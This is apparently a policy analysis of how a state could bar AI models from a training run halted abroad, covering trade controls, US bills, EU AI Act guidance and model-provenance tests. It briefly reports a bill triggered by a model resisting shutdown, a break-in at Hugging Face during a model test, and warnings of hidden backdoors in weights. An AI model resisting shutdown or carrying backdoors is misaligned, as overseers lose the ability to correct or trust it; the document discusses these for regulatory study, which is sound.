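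B must also decide which facts to keep the same when it imagines that the run took place in B. The size of the run, the data, the test results and the developer's safeguards should stay the same. B should ignore the lack of a licence from B, because the developer had no reason to seek one and every foreign run would otherwise fail. It is harder to decide how to treat location. If A stopped the run because the data centre in A was vulnerable to theft, and the one in C is well guarded, B should probably consider the security in C. The statute must also set the date as of which the run is judged. If B asks what a careful regulator would have known when the run passed 60 per cent, later proof that the model is safe cannot undo the breach, just as an importer cannot excuse a pirated book by showing that it does no harm. B could still provide a separate way to readmit such a model.

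B would have the advantage of not needing to prove where the training took place. Getty lost its claim about training in Britain because it lacked evidence on that point. If B's own developers must obey the stopping rule at home and the import test applies the same rule to everyone else, the location of the data centre does not affect the result. B would still need evidence of what happened during the run. A may have that evidence for the first 60 per cent, but only the developer and perhaps C would have it for the rest.

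The British knowledge requirement would also be worth copying. A shop or hosting company in B cannot reconstruct a training run, and punishing one that had no reason for suspicion would be harsh. B's regulator could publish a notice naming each model that fails the test, and from that date no business in B could claim not to know that the model had failed.

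## Sales, cloud hosting, app stores and stock listings as points of control

A notice that names a barred model has an effect only if businesses in B must act on it. B could address the notice to whoever sells access to the model, the cloud companies that run it, the app stores that distribute its software, and the public bodies that buy it. B also has some power over a developer that wants to raise money on a stock exchange in B.

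| Point of control | Whom the rule binds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of access | The developer or a reseller | Free downloads, accounts opened abroad, internal use |
| Cloud hosting in B | Cloud companies | Models that run abroad or on a customer's own machines |
| App stores | The companies that run the stores | Websites, programming interfaces, copies already installed |
| Government purchasing | Public bodies and their contractors | All other customers |
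| Stock exchange listing | The developer as a company | Developers with private or foreign funding |

### Selling access

If customers use the model online, the developer is the best business to bind, because it holds the weights, knows which model it is running and can cut off a customer at once. The US Commerce Department relied on this control in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, which it lifted later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). B's bar would be easier to comply with than that order, because it depends on customers' location and not their nationality. Developers can usually judge location from billing and network addresses, and several already decline to serve some countries.

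Some customers will get round these checks. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill in the House of Representatives, would penalise foreign businesses that sell accounts to Chinese and certain other users whom American developers exclude because of their location. A similar trade could supply people in B with accounts opened in C. Large companies would mostly avoid this trade because they would have to hide the payments from their own auditors, but individuals would run little risk.

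If the developer has no assets in B that could be used to collect a fine, B could bar local banks and card companies from passing on payments, or order internet providers to block the service. But a payment ban would not stop a free service, and users can avoid a block by routing their traffic through another country.

### App stores and hosting companies

The American law on TikTok tested what a state can do by regulating intermediaries. Congress passed it in April 2024 because it feared that China's government could use the video app, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect data on Americans and influence what they saw. The law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute, maintain or update the app for users in the United States. Companies that violated the ban, but not the app's users, faced penalties of up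 to $5,000 for each user who gained access through the violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a large store or hosting company risked hundreds of billions of dollars in penalties.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. TikTok and a group of its users had argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but held that the government had an important interest in keeping so many people's data from a foreign adversary and that the law did not burden more speech than necessary. It stressed that its decision was narrow.

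The intermediaries complied immediately. TikTok stopped working in the United States late on 18 January, hours before the deadline, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. Service resumed the next day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement when he took office. Apple and Google waited almost four more weeks to restore the app, until the Attorney General assured them by letter that they would not be liable. Trump kept postponing enforcement for a year, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. In January 2026 a new company with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent at which the law treats an app as under foreign control.

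B can copy this law's technique. The US government could not easily compel a company in Beijing, but it got quick results by threatening companies in California with penalties. The outcome also depended on whether the president would impose those penalties, and he was unwilling to. Hosting companies and app stores in B would watch for the same reluctance from their own government, especially if the barred model were popular.

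The law depended on who owned TikTok, so it is not a precedent for a process condition. ByteDance could comply by selling TikTok, without changing how the software was made. The developer of the relocated model could not comply by selling it to a company in B, because the weights would still come from the halted run. The Court's reasoning about data would not carry over either, since a cloud company can run the model inside B without sending anything to its developer.

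App stores are a weak point of control for AI models. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded the Chinese developer DeepSeek to withdraw its chatbot from local app stores. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could open the chatbot in a browser. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Business customers rarely need an app store, because their own software sends requests to the model through a programming interface.

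A rule for cloud companies would reach more business use, but how much depends on the service. Many cloud companies offer a choice of models and run the one the customer picks. Such a company knows which models it offers and can remove one within hours of a notice. It may also rent out bare machines, on which customers install whatever they like. It then cannot normally tell a barred model from any other program without inspecting the customer's files, which customers expect it not to do. B could reasonably forbid cloud companies to offer a barred model and require them to cut off any customer they learn is running one. Requiring them to search every rented machine would be much harder to justify.

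Neither duty matters if the developer runs the model in C and serves customers in B over the internet. Hosting in B mainly helps customers who want to keep their data there.

### Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy a model without regulating anyone else's trade, often without a new statute. In the United States, the main proposals to exclude Chinese models have started with government purchasing. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in July 2026 that the Department of War already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek. IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that he wanted to extend the ban to other Chinese models and to government contractors across the administration.

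The ban on contractors is the more powerful part because thousands of private firms sell to the government, while a ministry's own use of AI may be a small market. A 2018 American statute on Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers is a precedent. Since 2020, it has generally prevented agencies from contracting with a company that uses the listed equipment as a substantial part of any system, even in work unrelated to the contract. If B did the same with the relocated model, a bank or an engineering firm would have to choose between using the model and keeping its public contracts.

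Contractors may not know which AI models their software uses. Cotton gave the example of Cursor, a coding tool with an agent based on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He complained that large defence firms were using Cursor to write software for the Department of War. Such a firm has bought an American product and may never have asked which model it uses. B would need to require its suppliers to ask, and require software sellers to disclose the model.

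Cotton was concerned about the models' security and American dependence on China. He warned of hidden backdoors in the weights that an audit might miss. His proposal would therefore exclude models by country of origin, and a developer in China could not avoid exclusion by training more carefully. B could adopt a similar purchasing rule that instead excludes models produced by continuing a halted run, but the American proposal does not show how to apply such a criterion.

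### Stock exchange listing

A developer that keeps the relocated model for internal use has no customers for B to take away, but it may still need investors. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 made access to US stock exchanges depend on foreign governments' permission to inspect auditors.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American body, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers to see whether the auditors really checked the accounts. For years China did not let them do this freely, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Its securities law, as revised in 2019, bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and anyone there from handing over securities documents without official approval. The issue became urgent in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain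 listed in New York, admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales.

The Act started a clock for each company:

1. The Board determines that a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting the auditors in some place.
2. The Securities and Exchange Commission identifies every listed company that used one of those auditors for its annual report.
3. If the same company is identified three years in a row, the Commission must prohibit trading in its shares throughout the United States.

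The company can get the ban lifted by hiring an auditor that the Board can inspect. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period from three years to two.

The Board made its first determination in December 2021, covering all of mainland China and Hong Kong. Around 260 Chinese companies, together worth over a trillion dollars, were then listed on American exchanges. China resisted at first, then conceded in stages. In April 2022 its regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials had to lead any inspection in China. In August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York exchange. Two weeks later American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let the Board choose which audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview staff.

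More than thirty inspectors worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. In December the Board announced that it had obtained full access and withdrew its determination, which ended the countdown to delisting before any company had lost its listing. The Board later reported that inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined at two firms.

The Act is the closest precedent for getting B's inspectors into C, because it shows that a state can obtain another's consent by making access to its market depend on it. A similar law in B might require any listed company that trains large models to let an approved inspector examine its training logs and checkpoints, wherever they are. If the company's government refused, the company's shares would eventually stop trading in B. The inspectors could discover a relocated training run even if the developer never sold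 the resulting model.

Two things made the American case easier. The threatened delisting would have hurt hundreds of Chinese companies at once, which gave Beijing a strong reason to compromise, whereas C might have one listed developer and see little reason to open a data centre to inspectors for its sake. Training records are also more sensitive than audit papers, especially if C's government regards the model as a strategic asset. Even so, the first inspections began 21 months after the Act became law, and the developer in the example could finish its run in 46 days. A listing condition therefore suits a permanent duty of openness that B imposes before any dispute arises.

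A listing condition would also miss many developers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, listed in New York in 2014 and was among the companies at risk under the Act, but DeepSeek grew with money from a Chinese hedge fund and did not need a foreign stock listing. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. B can partly close this gap by restricting its own investors. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Like the condition B would set, that rule depends on how a system was trained, but it applies only to Chinese companies, and they can still raise money elsewhere.

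Like the ban on all of a developer's sales, delisting punishes the whole company, including products unrelated to the halted training run. Shareholders in B also bear part of the loss. A condition that requires only inspection is easier to defend, because the company can meet it without giving up the run. B would then have to decide what to do with the evidence from the inspection.

### American bills on dangerous and foreign models

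In 2026 members of Congress proposed several rules that could affect models trained abroad. None would exclude a model because a foreign authority had halted its training.

The bills that depend most directly on how a developer trained a model concern distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In April the White House accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of doing this to American models on a large scale without permission. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the State Department identify and publicly name those responsible. It defines an attack as extracting a closed model's abilities to build or improve another model while evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking the owner's terms of service. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis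 to Deterrence* dates the vote to 22 April, the day before the White House issued a memorandum on the same problem. A similar Senate bill, the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026, went to the Banking Committee in August.

Under the House bill, officials would consider putting the offending company on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it. The President could also freeze its American assets and forbid Americans to deal in its property. An export restriction would not keep the company's model out of the United States. Freezing its assets could keep the model out, because American customers could no longer pay for access, but it would also stop payments for the company's other products. The bill penalises the company for its training but does not settle the status of the model itself.

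B would find the bill's approach to evidence harder to copy. Under the bill, officials may infer the purpose of suspicious queries from their volume and pattern, the coordinated use of many accounts, or how their timing matches the development of another model. The American developer that received the queries has most of these records on its servers, but when a developer continues a halted run in C, the important records are in C.

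The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) concerns models in use, regardless of their training history. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least ten deaths, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill has no nationality test, so its wording covers a foreign developer that sells access to a covered model. The department could investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law", so it would still need foreign consent.

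A company is covered if it operates the model, makes it available to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the model must also have been worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The relocated model would easily meet this second test, since 10^27 operations would cost about $560 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier. But it would fail the revenue test when it went on sale, because a new model would have earned nothing the year before. The department could change these definitions by rule, and would need to do so to stop a dangerous model in its first months.

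Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill would not have covered that incident either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. In late November, the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, because otherwise it will lapse and he will have to introduce it again.

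Senate negotiators have discussed a power closer to B's bar. Stan (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

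Without a text, it is unclear whether the power would apply to foreign models. Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with models advanced enough to qualify. Whether foreign models are covered would depend largely on what "release" means. If it means offering a model to Americans, the government could block the sale of the relocated model. If it means the developer's decision to publish, the government could not stop a company in Hangzhou from uploading its weights to a server there.

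Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a useful definition for B. It covers any developer in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the total includes the original run and any later substantial modification, so a developer could not get below the threshold by stopping in one country and treating the rest as a new project in another. But the bill's duties concern transparency, audits and incident reports, and it would not bar models above the threshold.

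### Weights that anyone can download

All these controls work less well once the developer publishes the weights. There may be no sale to prohibit or account to close, and the developer can't recall the copies even if it wants to obey B.

B would probably start with the platforms that distribute weights. Most people find open models on a few large sites, and B could require any site within its jurisdiction to remove a named model, as the TikTok law did with app stores. The model would be less convenient to get but still available, because anyone with a copy could post it on a foreign site or a file-sharing network. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Somebody leaked them within about a week, and Meta's requests to remove copies did not stop them from spreading. B would probably find containment harder than Meta did, because the model's developer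 would want it to spread.

Rules could also bind cloud companies and commercial users. Running a large model takes expensive chips, so many firms that download one will rent machines or pay a cloud company to run it. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, told Reuters that the Chinese models it uses are open and "run only through approved US-based service providers". A rule for those providers would affect Airbnb even though it pays Alibaba nothing for a download. The rule would not affect a firm with its own chips, or a person running a smaller derivative model on a good home computer.

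A ban on business use would cover firms that run the model themselves. B could word it like the British rule against possessing infringing copies in the course of a business, and require regulated companies such as banks and hospitals to keep an inventory of their models. Most established firms would comply, because an unhappy employee could report them and the savings from a cheaper model would seldom justify the risk of prosecution. Small firms would be harder to monitor, and many would not know that a tool they had bought contained the banned model.

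The US government has considered a milder version of this. According to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried in November 2026 as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials had discussed making American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they used. The purpose was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the administration or would become a formal rule, and officials had not so far restricted Chinese AI companies. For B, disclosure would be a useful first step towards a ban, because the regulator would learn who uses the model and which suppliers provide it. On its own, disclosure relies on customers to object, and they may care more about a good price than about whether a training run in another country is halted.

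Private downloads are the remaining gap. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing AI technology developed in China, worded broadly enough to cover a person who downloads a Chinese model at home. Congress has not passed it. Enforcing such a ban would mean monitoring what people download or searching their computers, and courts might well object. In 2020 American judges blocked an attempt to ban TikTok, partly because the emergency powers it relied on do not extend to imports of "informational materials". The same limit might protect published weights, though no court has decided that. If it does, it could also restrict sanctions under the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which rest on the same powers.

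The gap matters most if the model helps people make weapons, because the few who would misuse it are also the least likely to obey a rule about downloads. B would then have to deter the developer from publishing the weights at all. But a developer that gives its model away has no sales of that model in B to lose, so B would have to threaten something else the developer wants there, such as income from its other products or access to investors.

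## Defining and identifying a model from a halted run

Cloud companies, app stores and public bodies can obey a bar only if they know which models it covers. B can publish the name of the relocated model, but the developer may rename it, train it further or use it to build other products. B therefore needs a definition that also covers models it hasn't named, and evidence that a particular model meets that definition.

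### Five products of one halted run

Suppose that after A's order someone offers each of these products in B:

1. The developer loads the checkpoint from A in C, completes the remaining 40 per cent and sells the finished model.
2. The developer leaves the checkpoint behind, repeats the whole run in C with the same code and data, and sells the result.
3. A software company fine-tunes the finished model on contracts and sells it to lawyers.
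4. Another company trains a smaller model on the finished model's answers.
5. The finished model writes an accounting program, which the developer sells.

The narrowest definition would cover one exact set of weights. B could identify it by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. But *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that a hash stops matching after any change to the weights. The definition would therefore miss the lawyers' version, and it would also miss the finished model if the developer trained it for another minute.

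B could instead bar every model that inherits weights from the halted run, whether through further training, compression or merging. This rule would cover the continued checkpoint and the lawyers' version, but not the repeated run or the smaller model, which both start from fresh random weights. It could also cover too much. Suppose A acted because of an ability that appeared halfway through, and another firm had lawfully licensed a checkpoint from the first tenth of the run. The rule would bar that firm's model even though it lacks the ability that worried A. B can avoid this by naming the earliest checkpoint the rule covers.

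B could more easily define a repeated run by who carries it out than by whether it uses the same code and data. The bar could cover any new run by the developer that A ordered to stop, or by a firm that received that developer's code or data, once the run passes the point where A stopped the original. Matching code and data is harder because developers rarely repeat a run exactly; they fix errors and add newer data. If B required an exact match, a developer could avoid the bar by making a small change, but if B accepted a rough match, the bar would also catch firms that happen to use the same public web pages and open-source code.

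B would have to revise that point regularly. Even at Barnett's lowest estimate of progress, a factor of three a year, a developer could achieve with 2 × 10^26 operations what had taken 6 × 10^26 in A a year earlier.

A rule about training on a barred model's answers would cover the smaller model. But people post such answers online, and a company that collects web pages will unknowingly train on some of these answers. B could limit the rule to companies that deliberately gathered the answers for training. Even then, the rule would cover a model that had learned contract law from the barred model but nothing about pathogens.

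Only a definition broad enough to cover anything the barred model helped to make would include the accounting program. The program has none of the model's abilities, and an inspector could not tell from the code which model wrote it. Under that definition, a firm whose engineers had used the model for one afternoon might lose the right to sell its main product. Goods made with a banned chemical but not containing it raise a similar problem. B would do better to exclude such software but still cover programs that run the barred model inside them.

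### When the EU treats a model as the same model

EU officials have faced the related problem of deciding who has duties under the AI Act when several companies work on one model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its answers. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. That life includes anything the provider later does to the model or has someone do on its behalf. The developer that completes its own run in C therefore has one model, whose life began in A, despite the move to another country. A repeated run starts with a new pre-training run, so the result is presumably a new model.

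The answer may change if the developer sells the checkpoint to an independent firm in C. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if the change is significant. As a rough test, the European Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used for the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says a modifying firm will become the provider only in exceptional circumstances.

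The firm in C becomes the provider because it adds 4 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold of 2 × 10^26, a third of the 6 × 10^26 performed in A. If A had halted the run at 80 per cent, the firm would have added only 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26, or a quarter, and would have stayed below the threshold. The dividing line is a halt at 75 per cent. A firm that does not know how much computation went into the original, and cannot estimate it, must use a lower threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A firm with 100,000 chips would pass that threshold in about nine hours.

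B should not use the one-third test to decide whether a bar still applies. Otherwise a firm could take the finished model, train it for another 3.4 × 10^26 operations and call the result new. The EU avoids this problem for models with systemic risk. If the original model was in that category, the European Commission presumes that the modified one is too, whoever the provider is. B could copy that rule, but not the EU's limit on documentation, under which a new provider need only document its own modification. B should leave that limit out because it would free the firm in C from any duty to describe the 60 per cent that A had stopped.

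### Which operations count

The Commission also says that, as a general rule, a provider must count all the computation that contributed to a model's abilities, including the computation behind any weights it started from or merged in. If the provider trained on artificial data that is not public, it must also count the computation used to generate that data, including examples it discarded. It may leave out tests, failed experiments that only informed its staff, and the training of a larger model whose answers it used for distillation.

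The last exclusion greatly affects the smaller model's total. Suppose the finished model has 10^12 parameters, or individual weights, and generates 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, of which the company keeps 10^12. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all of them takes about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the smaller model has 10^11 parameters, the Commission's formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 10^23 operations for training it on the tokens kept. The total is about 2.1 × 10^25, just over twice the threshold for systemic risk. If the generated text had already been public, the company would count only the 6 × 10^23 operations for training. It does not count the 10^27 operations used to train the finished model in either case.

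| Product | Inherits weights from A | Provider under the guidelines | Operations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued checkpoint | Yes | The developer | 10^27 |
| Repeated run | No | The developer, for a new model | 10^27 |
| Version for lawyers, with 10^24 operations of fine-tuning | Yes | The original developer | 1.001 × 10^27 |
| Smaller model trained on private answers | No | The company that trained it | 2.1 × 10^25 |
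| Accounting program | No | None, as it is not a model | None |

The continued checkpoint and the repeated run have the same total, as would an unrelated model of the same size. B can use the total to decide which models are large enough to examine, but not to determine where they came from. This test still misses some capable models. Ansari cites research on four ways to stay below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

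### A definition for the statute

Putting these pieces together, and assuming that B's own law would also have required the developer to stop, B could bar a model if any of the following is true:

- Its weights descend from a checkpoint named in B's notice, or from a later one, and someone trained it further after the order to stop.
- The developer under the order, or a firm that received its code or data, produced the model in a new run that went past the stopping point.
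- Someone deliberately trained it on the answers of a barred model, and B's tests find the ability that led to the halt.

This covers the continued checkpoint, the repeated run and the lawyers' version, but not the accounting program. Whether B bars the smaller model depends on a test of its abilities, so in that case B would be applying an ordinary product standard, and the model's origin would be a reason to test it. If A halted the run only as a precaution, there is no particular ability to test for, and B would have to bar either every model that learned from the relocated one or none of them.

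The definition will sometimes be too strict. A developer might repeat the run with safeguards that remove A's concern, or a company might merge a small share of the barred model into its own. B could exempt a repeated run if the developer shows that the reason for the halt no longer applies, and could exempt merges below a set share.

### Training records and operation counts

Only the developer's own records can provide evidence in every case. They would include dated logs, the data, the code, saved checkpoints, and bills for chips and electricity. Some EU rules already require parts of this. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a provider must state whether it trained on data generated by other models and, if so, name those models. An honest provider would reveal whether its model had learned from the relocated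 one.

A dishonest developer could alter its logs, so an auditor needs ways to check them. One way is to estimate the number of operations by two methods and compare the results. The European Commission accepts an estimate based on the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed achieved. It also accepts an estimate based on the model, which counts six operations per parameter per token.

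Suppose the developer claims that it trained the finished model from scratch in C. The model's size and data imply 10^27 operations, which would take 100,000 chips 116 days. If the data centre's records show that the chips worked on the model for only 46 days, 60 per cent of the operations must have taken place somewhere else. This gap is larger than the 30 per cent error the Commission allows in such estimates. But if A had halted the run after a quarter of the operations, the gap would be only 25 per cent, which is within the margin.

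This check needs records from C's data centre, and C may refuse to release them. It also can't detect a repeated run, because that run does use 10^27 operations in C.

### Proof of training data

Researchers have looked for stronger proof that a given run produced a given model. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their proposal built on proof of learning, in which the developer records the steps of a run so that someone else can repeat some of them.

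The developer keeps a transcript of the training data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. It also commits in advance to the run's random numbers, so that it cannot choose them later to support a false transcript. A verifier then picks a few segments of the run and repeats the training from each segment's first checkpoint to see whether the result is close to the next one. The verifier can also check for a temporary effect of training, which is that a model performs especially well on data it has just been trained on. If a checkpoint does not show this effect on the data that supposedly came just before it, the transcript is probably false.

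A complete transcript that starts from random weights would show that a model does not descend from A's checkpoint. It would also let an auditor compare the code and data with those used in A, which makes it the best evidence about a repeated run. But checking it takes a lot of computation. Repeating only 1 per cent of the work done in C would take 4 × 10^24 operations, or 46 days on 1,000 chips. The verifier would also see the developer's most valuable secrets, so it might have to work inside the data centre.

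The method works only if the developer kept the transcript. Thakur and Khoury object to proof of learning for this reason, since models already on the market generally have no such record. B could require transcripts for future large runs, but it needs another method for older models and for developers who refuse.

### Comparing two sets of weights

A model's weights keep traces of where its training began. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the order of a network's internal units. These units could be in any order without changing what the model does, and their order in a particular model depends on its random starting weights. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the paired units are in the same positions far more often than expected by chance, the two models share an ancestor.

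In a trial on 21 open models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs, the test identified all 69 related pairs. For each one, the probability that independent models would match so closely was practically zero. Because the test calculates this probability exactly, a regulator could choose its false-alarm rate in advance, such as one in a million. The simple version of the test fails if someone rearranges the units afterwards. A second version works despite rearranged units or changes of architecture, but its false-alarm rate is only an empirical estimate.

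One of the related models had received further training equal to 37.5 per cent of the original budget. In the example, the run in C adds 67 per cent to the work done in A, so the result is encouraging but does not quite cover B's case. Zhu and colleagues also treat two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers. Their test would therefore normally find both the repeated run and the smaller model independent.

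Thakur and Khoury's test has the same limits. They remove a pattern that all trained networks of a certain type share and compare what is left. On small language models with about 30 million parameters, all 21 related pairs scored higher than all 24 unrelated pairs, and the unrelated pairs included models trained on another model's answers. They set the threshold for a match at the highest score among models known to be independent. With 19 of these comparison models, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, and B would need 99 to bring it down to 1 in 100. The comparison models must have as many layers as the suspect model, and of the same width, and hardly anyone will have trained 99 independent models of the same shape as a developer's largest one.

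Neither test shows which model came first. That could matter if the developer in C says that its model is older and that the run in A began from a copy of it. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers the order using a third related model. Two models fine-tuned separately from one parent usually change in unrelated ways. If the changes are equally large and at right angles, the three models form a triangle with an angle of 90 degrees at the parent and 45 degrees at each child. Of the two disputed models, the one with the wider angle is therefore probably the parent. In a study of 176 models from 16 families, this method identified the parent correctly in 95.3 per cent of decisions, judged against the lineage the models' publishers declared, so a regulator would still get about one case in 21 wrong.

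All these tests need the suspect's weights, which B could demand as a condition of sale, and something from A to compare them with. If A let the developer leave with the only copy of the checkpoint, B would have nothing to compare. A may also be unwilling to send a dangerous model abroad as evidence. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a tool by two independent researchers, suggests a way round both problems. It reduces a model to a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes, made up of samples and measurements from its weights, and nobody could run the model from that. A could make a fingerprint when it issues the order and share it with any state that wants to apply a bar.

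Bin Adil and Aamir used a tool to test 15 real models against eight possible ancestors. It found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, with no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. That sample is too small to show that false matches are very rare, since a tool that wrongly matched up to about 3 per cent of unrelated pairs could have made no errors by luck. They consider a false accusation the worst failure, so the tool gives no firm verdict when it puts the probability of descent between 50 and 90 per cent. It can also estimate how much each ingredient contributed to a merged model. In one case its estimates were within 0.011 of the published shares, which would be precise enough to apply a minimum share for merges.

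### Asking the model questions

If the developer refuses to hand over the weights, B can still query the model as any customer would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by giving both the same random prompts and counting how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares this result with how often the suspected derivative agrees with a group of control models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches were correct, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models.

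Li and colleagues repeated this test on their own collection. They identified 146 of 160 derived models and got one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs. Those results are good for checking a few suspected models, but less impressive for screening B's whole market. If 10,000 models were on sale and ten descended from the barred one, a test with the same error rates would identify about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about four others, so nearly a third of the flagged models would be false matches. If B tested only 20 suspected models, half of them derived from the barred one, it would expect almost no false matches.

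Records from A could make questioning more precise. Language models remember data from late in their training better than data from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measured the likelihood a suspect model assigned to each training example and checked whether it rose with the example's position in the original run. If the original developer shuffled its data randomly, an independent model should show this pattern only by chance.

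They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most 1 in 100 million. They also detected the order of the first pass through the data in a model that had since trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although this took 256 million tokens of queries. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a relocated run. If A's regulator had copied the data order for the first 60 per cent of training, B could test the finished model without seeing its weights. The same test should also detect a repeated run that used the data in the same order, but not one that reshuffled it.

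Working out a whole family history from a model's outputs is harder. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct 25 family trees from the probabilities that models gave to known examples. They identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing in most of the trees. They assumed that they had every model in the tree and knew every task used for fine-tuning. Another method, in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), returns a list of possible ancestors that should contain all the real ones at a chosen level of confidence. It allows for merges and several rounds of fine-tuning. Both methods could help an investigator decide which models to examine, but a regulator should not exclude a model on that evidence alone.

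Later training and deliberate attempts to disguise a model can weaken all these kinds of evidence. Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for developers who are not trying to evade it, and warn that heavy changes may leave too little similarity to detect. However, disguising a model can make it perform worse. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' study, the three models with the weakest evidence had also become much worse at predicting text than the models they came from.

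| Evidence | Continued checkpoint | Repeated run | Fine-tuned version | Model trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete training records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operation count | If the gap is large | No | No | No |
| Comparison of weights | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison of answers | Usually | Not reliably | Usually | Not reliably |
| Order of the training data | Usually | Only if the order was the same | Usually | Unknown |

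### Who has to prove it

If B's regulator must prove that a model meets the definition, weak evidence will let barred models in. The query test would miss one or two in ten derived models even if nobody had tried to hide their origin. A developer that repeated the run with newly shuffled data would nearly always get its model in, because only its own records could show what it had done and it would have no reason to produce them.

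If every developer must instead prove that its model does not come from a halted run, B will shut out many honest ones. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model. A university group that adapted an open model two years ago may have no logs left. Careful developers also make documentation errors. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that a model popular with researchers had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one its documentation named. A regulator that treated every such discrepancy as evidence of a halted run would punish developers for poor record-keeping.

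The EU puts the burden on the developer only after its model crosses a measurable threshold, the amount of computing at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The European Commission is more lenient about models on the market before August 2025. Their providers need not retrain them to make up for missing information about past training, but must disclose and justify the gap. B could treat models trained before its own law the same way.

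A provider can answer the EU's presumption by testing its own model, but proving that a model does not derive from a halted run may require records from years ago. B should therefore require evidence beyond the model's size before it shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The developer could be on a list of suspect firms, which B might copy from the American forced-labour law and extend to firms that received the halted run's code or data. Alternatively, a test could match the model with the halted run.

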